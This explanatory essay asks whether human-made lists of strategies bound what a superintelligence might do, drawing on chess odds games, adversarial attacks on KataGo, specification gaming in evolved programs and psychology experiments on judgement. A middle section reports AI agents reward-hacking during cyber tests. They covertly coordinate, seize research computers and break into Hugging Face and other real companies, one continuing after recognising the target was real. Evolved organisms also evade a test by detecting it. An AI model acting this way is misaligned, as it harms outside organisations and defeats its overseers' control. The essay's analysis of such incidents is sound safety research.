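| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2,714 | 75% of 59 games |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2,166 | 71% of 31 games |
| Queen for knight | 3 minutes, or a similar limit | Mostly International Masters, the title below grandmaster | Over 86% of the first 300 games |
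| Queen for knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Xiong | 14 of 34 points |

These are the project's own figures. The prize rules also affected the second event, because players who might have settled for a draw had to take risks to win.

The old calculation is surprisingly accurate for slow games. A rook is worth about five pawns, so Leela should play at about 2,500 without one, and the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a player rated 2,400 would break even against it. For a missing knight, the calculation gives 2,900, which is too high, since the project estimates 2,600.

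The prediction fails badly for fast games. The project reports that to break even in blitz against Leela without its queen, a person needs a rating of about 2,400, nearly International Master strength and some 700 points above the calculated figure. At rook odds, Leela's rating was about 600 points lower in slow chess than in blitz. If the drop is similar at queen odds, Leela would play slow games at about 1,800 and a grandmaster would still beat it easily. The prediction was therefore probably right for slow chess, but it did not show how much the result would depend on the time limit.

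Time matters so much because of how Leela plays. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds games, playing the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension. Leela avoids exchanges, blocks the position and sometimes gives away even more material to create chances. In the queen-for-knight games, its opponents typically needed more than 70 moves to win, and many ran short of time or made a mistake first. A commenter in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), a forum discussion of the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura's games against the program, says it picks the trickiest move instead of the strongest. He thinks this works very well against people and probably less well against other engines.

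### A weak strategy that beats KataGo

Leela overcomes a disadvantage by exploiting human weaknesses, and superhuman programs have weaknesses too. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its moves in any position.

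Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked this strategy, they trained a new adversary that got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million steps before each move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

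Amateurs can beat the adversaries at Go, but human experts learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

Wang and colleagues say such an adversary gives a lower bound on how exploitable its opponent is. They use the term correctly, because they had a complete strategy, played it in more than a thousand games and counted the wins.

After KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to the program's training, the original adversary stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against the improved versions. One won 65% of games against the version of December 2023, and another won 56% against the version of May 2024 even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move. A third won 91% of its games with an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two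 stones needlessly, though it did worse when KataGo searched further.

The researchers also tried two defences of their own. First, they trained KataGo to resist an adversary, then trained the adversary to beat it again, for nine rounds. The final version rarely lost to attacks it had already met, but a new adversary with less than 5% as much training as KataGo beat it in 81% of games. They also built a Go program with a different type of neural network, and the ring attack beat it too. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which people can easily learn to defend against.

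The Go program KataGo has the kind of blind spot that could make a superintelligence miss a strategy on a human list. It plays far better than any person but lacks a defence that amateurs can learn. Training it on examples did not solve the problem, because it learned to handle those examples without learning the general idea. KataGo can't read an explanation, though, and a system that could might do better.

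The attacks are weaker evidence that people could defeat a superintelligence, because the adversaries could lose any number of practice games against a fixed copy of KataGo, while a real opponent might learn from its first defeat.

### Tested moves and untested plans

Human Go openings were a true lower bound because they met all four conditions before any strong program existed. The moves were legal, both players had the stones and the time to make them, the openings had held up against strong opponents, and anyone can play a move by placing a stone on the board. A program that copied these openings would start at least as well as the experts.

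Even this list depended partly on reputation. Beheim describes an eighth move that had become popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable record of wins. It vanished from professional play soon after Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, criticised it in 1996. Lists of AI strategies depend much more on their authors' judgement, because most of the strategies have never been tried against an opponent. Hacking and fraud have some record of success, but no complete takeover plan has one.

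Real conflicts also have no fixed rules. An AI might do something that nobody had counted as a move, and its opponents might end the contest by switching off its computers. A player who starts a chess game without a rook can replace it only by promoting a pawn, but an AI that started with little money could earn more.

With those differences in mind, the odds games suggest that greater skill can make up for a large disadvantage, though a much smaller one when the opponent has time to think. They also suggest that below some level of resources, no amount of skill is enough to win. Leela without a rook still has 15 of its 16 pieces. A player with only a king can never give checkmate, so even a perfect player could at best draw. An AI on a few servers would likewise have to gain resources before its skill could decide the outcome.

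Leela's odds-playing versions had also played over a million games by December 2025, and the volunteers had repeatedly adjusted them based on the results. An AI that had to succeed on its first attempt would have no such record to learn from. Its opponents might also be better equipped than Leela's. The organisers refused to give the prize to anyone they suspected of using a chess engine, because a person with an extra rook and an ordinary engine would almost certainly win.

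## Unforeseen solutions found by evolved programs and AI agents

AlphaGo surprised experts partly because it played better than they did, but much simpler programs also find solutions that nobody expected. In digital evolution, a computer makes many copies of a design with small random changes, scores each copy using a rule called a fitness function, and breeds the next generation from the copies that score best. The procedure includes no planning and no model of what the design is for.

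Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) gathered first-hand accounts of surprising results from digital evolution researchers and published 32 of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Most had previously spread only by word of mouth, because researchers tended to regard such results as bugs to fix.

### Meeting the rule without doing the task

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures built from blocks and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would develop limbs or slither like snakes. Instead they became tall and rigid and fell over, moving fast enough to score well.

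GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving it, produced similar results. In one experiment, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. One version deleted the files, after which the scoring code gave every version a perfect score.

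In 1997, a class at the University of Texas held a tournament for programs that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved program often won by opening with a move very far away. The other programs enlarged their record of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. Yudkowsky imagined a tic-tac-toe player that won by acting on the world outside the board, and this simple program had already won by crashing its opponents' software. Yudkowsky thinks most stories about surprising AI programs fit his point that a less intelligent system can still surprise people.

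Other solutions did exactly what the researchers had asked. One team wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage, so it searched for the fastest gait for each combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground all the time, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The researchers had wrongly treated their own list of gaits as an upper bound.

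A long search can still miss something. People had played the arcade game Q\*bert for decades when an evolved program found a sequence of moves that made the game award points almost without limit. This raised the best score by a program from around 24,000 to nearly a million. Even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug. The players' search would score highly on Dellsén's indicators for the number of people and the time they spent. But most players were presumably trying to finish the levels, so they were much less likely to find a bug than a good way to play.

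Some of the surprising solutions would not work in the real world. An evolved design for an optical system performed twice as well as the best previous ones, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Physicists looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms got one in which every atom occupied the same point. After they corrected their model, they got another physically impossible answer. A program for braking aircraft produced forces so large that the number rolled over to zero, so the simulation recorded a gentle landing. A strategy missing from human-written lists can therefore be worthless in practice, and a high score in a simulation shows only that the strategy works in that simulation.

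### A circuit that became a radio

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a surprise that occurred in physical hardware, so a faulty simulator could not have caused it. Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so he wanted to do without one. He plugged ten transistors into a board of electronic switches, let a computer evolve the connections between them, and scored each circuit by running it.

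In early trials he rewarded only oscillation, and the search made no progress because random circuits almost never oscillate. He therefore decided to reward any strong output, even if it was just noise. For a circuit with an average frequency f above 60 cycles a second, the rule was

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|).

Here a is the strength of the output, k is a constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings. A circuit scored well if its output was strong, steady and close to the target frequency.

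Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. But some circuits that scored well had a weak output whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were apparently picking up radio waves from nearby computers and amplifying them.

For several reasons, the designers' model of the task did not include a radio. An oscillator makes its own signal, so the experiment had no intended input, and signals in the room seemed irrelevant. The equipment measured only the output and could not distinguish a signal a circuit had generated from one it had received. It took its 20 readings over two thousandths of a second, and a radio signal could look steady for that long. The reward for strong output, which Layzell had added to get the search started, favoured amplifiers.

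A radio also needs an aerial, which Layzell had not supplied. The metal tracks on the circuit board could act as one, and an open switch provided the very high electrical resistance that the circuit needed to detect such faint signals. The evolved circuits used both the ten transistors, which were the official components, and the parts that connected them.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced this result. A programmer has to decide beforehand which outside effects can reach a simulated circuit, and leaves out whatever seems irrelevant to keep the calculation manageable. A simulated laboratory would have contained no radio waves unless somebody had thought to include them. People who write strategy lists have the same difficulty, because they can only list strategies that use things they have thought of.

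Layzell ignored frequencies below 60 cycles a second so that interference from the British mains supply, at 50, would not be mistaken for oscillation. He did not foresee a signal from the building's computers.

An engineer who saw only the circuit diagram and did not know about the nearby computers would probably not have recognised the circuit as a way to get a high score. The circuit resembles the air conditioner in the 11th century in that respect. But the missing fact was about one room rather than an undiscovered law of nature, and people who examined the circuit could work out what it was doing.

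Solutions of this kind are also fragile. Some of Layzell's real oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and circuits from his earlier experiments worked only while connected to the measuring instrument. Lehman and colleagues describe a circuit evolved by Adrian Thompson that could tell two tones apart, but only on one chip and at the temperature of his laboratory. It performed worse when he disabled parts that had no connection to the rest of the circuit. Thompson's search also took 5,000 generations, in which failures had almost no consequences. An AI with only one attempt could not search this way, and a plan that depended on the conditions in one room would be of little use elsewhere.

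### AI agents that reached real systems during tests

Modern AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, have much more knowledge and foresight than an evolved circuit. Developers test how well agents can hack by asking them to break into practice systems that are supposed to be cut off from the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, each disclosed that their agents had broken into real systems during testing.

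OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the first case. The agents reached the internet, gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI attributes most of this to an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its current models at the time.

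The agents were looking for answers to the test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write his company's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI calls the behaviour reward hacking, which means getting a reward in a way the system's developers did not intend. Sims's falling creatures and GenProg's deleted files are older examples, but this time the agents entered another company's computers.

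OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and did not expect them to cooperate. But they found a way to leave messages for one another, divided the work and shared what they discovered. OpenAI thinks this cooperation came from other training in which it had allowed agents to work in teams.

The agents cooperated mostly on the hardest problems. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The elbow-walking robot similarly found its unexpected gait when the rules excluded all the normal ones. Developers might therefore expect more unlisted strategies in tests with no known solution.

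The attack also depended on a mistake. Most of the agents already had the correct answer, but they had read about the test online and believed that the answer alone would not count. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the extra check they expected, so the break-in did not improve their scores. Someone listing what a well-informed agent would do to pass the test would have had no reason to include the break-in.

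Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then checked its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. In each case Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that provided the test environment had left a connection open.

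In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of the same name and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued.

In the second case, harmful software that Claude Mythos 5 had made for the exercise ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used information from it to get further into that company's systems. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that its plan would be wrong if it was on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

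In the third case, an unreleased test model got into another company's application, worked out that the company was real, and stopped without being told to.

Claude used basic, well-known techniques in all three cases, so a complete list of hacking methods would have included everything it did. The surprise was that a real company's systems were within reach, and that a model would attack them while believing it was playing a game.

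### What the developers had listed beforehand

Both companies had published lists of ways their systems might cause serious harm. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (April 2025) reported that OpenAI had added research categories to its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on AI abilities that could cause severe harm. The new categories covered whether a model could evade safeguards or conceal its abilities. OpenAI named five: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance, autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. It was still developing threat models for them, which are written accounts of who or what could cause harm, by which routes and with which abilities.

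Two other documents, both online before July 2026, were more specific. OpenAI's summary of its risk thresholds included, under cybersecurity, the danger that a model might use long-range autonomy to compromise the company's own infrastructure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defined loss of control to include a model that evades its developer's controls.

OpenAI had therefore named both the general category and the target of the intrusion into its own research computers. It had also named the general category of the Hugging Face break-in, but these entries did not describe agents taking separate tests joining forces to attack another company and find the answers. Cooperation between models was not a new idea, though, as Anthropic had already used limited opportunity for collusion as a heading in its argument that Claude could not undermine its safety tests.

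That heading comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which Anthropic published in February, before the earliest of its three incidents in April. The report covers four kinds of catastrophic risk. Two involve chemical and biological weapons, one involves automated research, and one involves sabotage. Anthropic defined sabotage as a model misusing its access within an organisation to tamper with its systems or decisions in a way that makes a future catastrophe more likely. The report discusses eight routes under separate headings, followed by a section for others.

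The organisations that Claude broke into had never given it access, so the incidents fall outside a strict reading of this definition. None of the eight headings refers to an attack on an unrelated company during a test. The closest is probably "Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation", but Anthropic found that Claude had not copied itself out of the test environment.

A looser reading gives a different answer, because Anthropic also wrote that this threat concerned AI causing harm on its own, possibly through an innocent mistake in a high-stakes situation. That description fits Mythos 5 and the unreleased model fairly well, since both thought the real systems were simulated, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued after recognising a real company.

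| What happened | Closest published entry | General category named beforehand? | Particular route named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents took control of OpenAI research computers | OpenAI, on compromise of its infrastructure | Yes | Partly: the target, but not cooperation between agents |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face for test answers | OpenAI, on evading a developer's controls | Yes | Not in that entry |
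| Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it knew was real | Anthropic, on sabotage | Only on a loose reading | Not among the eight headings |
| Mythos 5 got into a security company's systems by mistake | Anthropic, on sabotage and innocent mistakes | Only on a loose reading | Not among the eight headings |
| An unreleased model got into a company's application, then stopped | Anthropic, on sabotage and innocent mistakes | Only on a loose reading | Not among the eight headings |

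Anthropic had limited its report to the catastrophic risks it considered most urgent, and none of its three incidents was a catastrophe. The report did not claim to predict every break-in, so it would be unfair to judge it by that standard. But the incidents exposed a faulty assumption. Anthropic wrote afterwards that a test containing only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk because nothing inside it is real, and that it needed to change how it modelled such threats. OpenAI has also said that it needs a broader approach than its current framework.

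### Broad and narrow entries

Whether an incident counts as foreseen depends heavily on how broad the list's entries are. The statement that a model might evade its developer's controls covers an escape by any method, for any reason, to any destination, so almost any escape would seem to confirm it. Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know about it, and a broad entry makes that error easier to make.

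Some invented figures show why covering more events need not give more protection. Suppose that an incident could happen by any of 1,000 equally likely routes. A broad entry covers 400 of them, and a narrow list names ten. The broad entry has a 40% chance of covering the next incident, compared with 1% for the narrow list. But suppose that staff have time to block only ten routes. With the narrow list, they block all ten and prevent 1% of incidents. With the broad entry, they must choose ten routes from 400, so the chance that they block the right one is

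0.4 × 10/400 = 1%.

The broad entry covers 40 times as many incidents but prevents no more of them.

This changes if one precaution can block many routes. Before each test, Anthropic and its partner could have checked that the machines had no internet connection, which would have prevented all three of Anthropic's incidents, whatever Claude had tried to do. An entry such as "the test machines might be connected to the internet" is narrow enough that staff would know what to check, yet it covers many of the things an agent might do with the connection.

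Charles Ofria, one of the researchers in Lehman's collection, needed three attempts to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He first tested each new mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying while it lasted. He then made the test look like their normal environment, and they evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so many slipped through. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking how fast the organisms copied themselves in the main population and removing any that outpaced their ancestors. This worked however they had become faster, whereas the first two measures each dealt with a particular route.

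OpenAI had a similar problem when it fixed particular weaknesses. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the unauthorised message system and others gaining forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the messages were. Their staff closed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI had named the broad danger in its published policies and had seen a specific example, but it did not stop the tests in time.

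Investigators later adjusted OpenAI's monitoring software to look for more precise descriptions of the types of behaviour seen in the incident, then ran the software on earlier training records. They found that unauthorised messages and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had both become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model.

### Cases in which nothing surprising happened

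Collections of surprises leave out the experiments that went as expected. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions and called the result a "greatest hits" collection. The researchers who sent in the 90 had already left out their uneventful experiments. People mention the evolved radio much more often than the ten runs that produced the oscillators Layzell wanted.

One real example is enough to prove that unlisted strategies exist, but estimating how often systems find them also requires a count of the cases in which they don't. Anthropic's review provides such a count. Six of the 141,006 runs it examined led to unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500.

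At that rate, a developer that conducted 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of seeing at least one such case. With 100,000 runs, the chance would be nearly 99%. These figures are rough because they treat the runs as independent, although four of the six cases involved the same evaluation. Anthropic did not report how many runs had a working internet connection. If only a few did, Claude may have broken into real systems at a much higher rate when it could reach them.

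Published cases also omit surprises that nobody has noticed. Anthropic started its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, about three months after its own earliest incidents. When it published its account, it had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

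## Experiments on how people judge lists and detailed stories

Anyone who relies on a list of strategies has to judge how likely its entries are to work and how much it leaves out. Psychologists have tested both judgements since the 1970s, using lists and stories about familiar subjects such as cars, illnesses and elections. Participants tended to give too little weight to what a list omitted, and to judge a story too likely when it included plausible details.

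### The car that will not start

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes, and engineers use them for complex machinery such as reactors. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed college students a fault tree for a car that fails to start. Its branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, mischief, and a final branch for "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch had caused.

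Two more groups saw a pruned tree, with three of the six named branches removed. In the instructions, the researchers warned every group that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of the delays to the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 7.8% to "all other problems". Removing those three branches from the diagram doesn't change how often such problems cause delays, so students who never saw them should have attributed 46.8% to "all other problems". Its share only about doubled, according to *Facts vs. Fears*, a later account by the same researchers (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). The students attributed the remaining delays to the branches they could see.

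| Who saw the pruned tree | Missing branches | Share "all other problems" should have had | Share it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 47% | 14% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 61% | 23% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44% | 22% |

The mechanics repaired such faults for a living and had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were. That is a little harsh, since the mechanics gave "all other problems" half of what they should have and the students gave it only about a third. But the mechanics still assigned half of the share that belonged outside the diagram to the branches inside it.

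In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought that cars failed to start less often overall. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that when they split one branch of causes into two, people thought that part of the tree was more important.

### Why the missing causes disappear

The researchers attribute this to availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. If a diagram shows the battery but leaves out the ignition, it makes people think of flat batteries but doesn't remind them of ignition faults.

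Edward Hirt and John Castellan offered another explanation in 1988. The branches have vague boundaries, so someone who sees no ignition branch may remember ignition faults but count them as battery problems or "other engine problems". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, also consider a third possibility, that people assume the diagram includes the main causes. A small share for "all other problems" would then be a reasonable guess.

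Moving faults between headings would explain the shares, but it would not change the total number of failures. In the second study, people who saw a pruned tree gave a lower total, so they were probably overlooking some causes altogether or trusting the tree too much. Trusting the tree is reasonable when an experienced mechanic drew it, but much less so for a list of what a superintelligence could do, because nobody who writes such a list has ever seen a superintelligence.

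In 1988, Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found the same effect among professional managers, and reduced it by asking the managers to add more causes to the tree.

People can also treat what they have experienced as a complete list of what can happen. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who in the early 1960s studied people living on flood plains. He found that they had trouble imagining a flood that had never happened, and that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about.

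Asking people for bounds directly does not solve the problem. In many experiments, researchers have asked people for lower and upper bounds with a 98% chance of containing the true value. The true value should fall outside those bounds 2% of the time, but Slovic and colleagues report that it fell outside 20% to 50% of the time. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the seven ranges contained it.

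### Stories that seem likelier than their parts

Adding a detail to a story cannot make it more probable, because the detail is one more thing that has to be true. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman call this the conjunction rule. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), they describe many ways to get people to break it, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

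Their best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the feminist bank teller, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. When they described Linda only as "a 31-year-old woman", almost nobody made this mistake. The students seem to have judged how well each answer matched the description instead of how likely it was.

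Physicians made the same error despite their medical training. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 physicians problems such as one about a patient with a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. When physicians could directly compare a rare symptom alone with the same symptom plus a common one, an average of 91% ranked the combination as more likely.

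The experiment closest to AI scenarios took place at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both this suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events, so the forecasters judged the more demanding outcome to be more than three times as likely.

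These two averages cannot both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. Perhaps the story about Poland made a remote event seem too likely. Or perhaps the forecasters who were asked only about diplomatic relations didn't think of Poland, and so put the chance of a suspension too low.

People who argue from AI scenarios face the same choice. The probability of a particular takeover story is a lower bound on the probability of a takeover by any route, so a reader who finds the story more likely than the general claim must lower the first estimate or raise the second. Which one to change depends on whether the story's steps would work, and vivid details don't show whether they would.

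Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that something is feasible and even setting bounds on judged probabilities. They warn against using scenarios as the main way to estimate a probability. People more readily believe in a chain of steps that each seem likely than in a failure that could occur in many unlikely ways. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario is a chain of this kind, and its microscopic robots are much easier to picture than the many small ways it could go wrong.

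### Are these really mistakes?

Critics have argued that participants in these experiments understood the questions differently than the researchers intended. Someone who reads "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" might take the shorter statement to imply that Linda is not a feminist.

Tversky and Kahneman tested several interpretations like this one. After the medical problems, they asked 62 physicians whether they had taken a symptom to be the patient's only one, and 60 said no. In another version, which didn't mention probability, students bet on sequences of red and green rolls of a die. One sequence was the same as another with a green roll added at the front, so it could win only if the shorter one did. But the die had more green faces than red, which made the longer sequence look more typical, and 65% of the students who played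 for real money chose it.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that such errors can disappear if researchers ask about numbers of cases instead of probabilities. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* and has some sympathy for Gigerenzer's research programme, but much less for his attempt to discredit the original findings.

Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support Gigerenzer, because rewording a problem removed most of the errors but not all of them. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students made the error of giving a higher figure for the second group. When the researchers asked for the number out of 100 men instead, the error rate fell to 25%, and it fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Tversky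 and Kahneman also say that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the high rates don't show how often people reason this way in daily life.

A forecaster could use this method to ask how many of 100 imagined futures include an AI takeover, and in how many of those the AI uses nanotechnology to take over. That would make the contradiction easier to notice, but it would not provide the evidence that a real survey of 100 men does, because nobody can count the futures.

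### Imagining an event

People sometimes judge an event more likely just because they have imagined it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then gave the candidate it had imagined winning a better chance than the other group did, although neither group had learned anything new about the candidates.

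Trying to imagine something can make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues told students that an invented disease was spreading on campus. Students who imagined having it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to.

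These results could affect both sides of an argument about superintelligence. A story about a pandemic or a stolen password may seem likelier because it is easy to picture. A strategy that uses facts nobody knows is almost impossible to picture, so people may give it too little weight even after hearing why such strategies might exist.

Slovic and colleagues describe a similar case outside the laboratory. Leading researchers on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, publicly raised the remote risk that new organisms might escape. At first people praised them for it. Then the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

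### Support theory

Tversky and Derek Koehler tried to explain many of these results together in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Let s(H) be the support for a claim H, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging, and let s(A) be the support for the alternative. The judged probability of H is then

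s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

The theory's main assumption is about splitting a claim into parts, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking. If H is true whenever H1 or H2 is true, and the two cannot both be true, then

s(H) ≤ s(H1) + s(H2).

Naming the parts of a category reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the ones they had thought of more prominent. Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about the causes of death in the United States. On average, students gave a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. When students judged the parts separately, they gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and other natural causes 33%, which adds up to 73%.

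Unpacking the alternative to an event lowers the event's judged chance. Suppose, using invented figures, that "an AI takes over" and "people stop it" each have a support of 10, so a reader puts the chance of a takeover at 50%. An author then describes five ways an AI might take over, which raises the support for a takeover to 18 and the judged chance to 18 / 28, or about 64%. If a critic describes five equally persuasive ways to stop it, the judged chance returns to 50%. This effect is a psychological counterpart to Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky lets attackers fill in the details later but does not do the same for defenders.

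Some results don't fit the theory. It implies that the judged probabilities of a claim and its opposite should add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found that they can add up to more or less than that, and proposed an extended theory. In 2004, Steven Sloman and colleagues found that unpacking a category into untypical examples, such as the rarer fatal diseases, led people to judge the whole category less likely than when it was not unpacked.

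This suggests that a list of takeover scenarios might not frighten its readers and could even reassure them. If the examples seem far-fetched, readers may judge the general danger by them and forget the more ordinary possibilities.

### The optimiser's curse

The fault-tree and conjunction experiments concern errors in how people judge. Even an author whose estimates were right on average would overrate the scenario he chose as the best on a list, because he chose it for its high estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when someone estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate.

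Their simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero. The analyst doesn't know this and estimates each one separately. The estimates are right on average, but have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The analyst chooses the option with the highest estimate, which is usually too high by luck. That estimate averages 0.85, although the chosen option is worth nothing. With ten options, all still worth zero, the highest estimate averages 1.54.

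A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) covers options of any value. Let V(i) be the estimate for option i and μ(i) its true value. Let c be the option with the highest estimate, and b the option that is really best. Then

V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(b) − μ(b),

because c has at least as high an estimate as b and no higher a true value. The right-hand side is the error in the estimate for b, which averages zero. The overestimate on the left must therefore average zero or more.

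The problem shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one is then easier to recognise. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, an analyst with the same random errors picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave that overestimate as only 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this after a reader found a mistake in their simulation. The overestimate therefore shrinks more slowly than they had thought as the options grow further apart.

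Suppose that an author drafts ten takeover scenarios and publishes the most convincing one. For simplicity, suppose also that each has a 10% chance of working, and that the author's estimates are typically off by 5 percentage points in either direction. The best-looking scenario will seem to have a chance of 10 + 1.54 × 5, or about 18%. If the author drafts 100, that figure rises to about 23%. Readers who see only the published scenario can't tell how many the author drafted.

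The optimiser's curse weakens even the most cautious way of reading a strategy list, which is to rely only on its best entry, because the curse inflates the estimate for that entry. If the estimates share an error, such as too much confidence that an AI could stay hidden, choosing among them adds less to the overestimate, but the shared error remains.

Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. If the true probabilities of the ten scenarios varied about as much as the author's errors, it would be best to move each estimate halfway to the average. On a list averaging 10%, an estimate of 18% would then become 14%. Ben-Haim objects that the analyst needs a source for the prior probabilities. An oil company can use the results of earlier wells, but there is no record of takeover attempts by superintelligences.

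### When both errors occur together

A vivid list can lead readers to overestimate how likely its entries are and underestimate how likely the strategies it leaves out are. These errors push their estimate of the total danger in opposite directions, so it may be too high, too low or about right.

Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance of happening by a route on a list and a 15% chance of happening by some other route, and that it cannot happen by both. The true chance of the disaster is then 20%.

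| | Listed routes | Other routes | Total | List's share of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chances | 5% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| First reader | 10% | 3% | 13% | 77% |
| Second reader | 30% | 3% | 33% | 91% |

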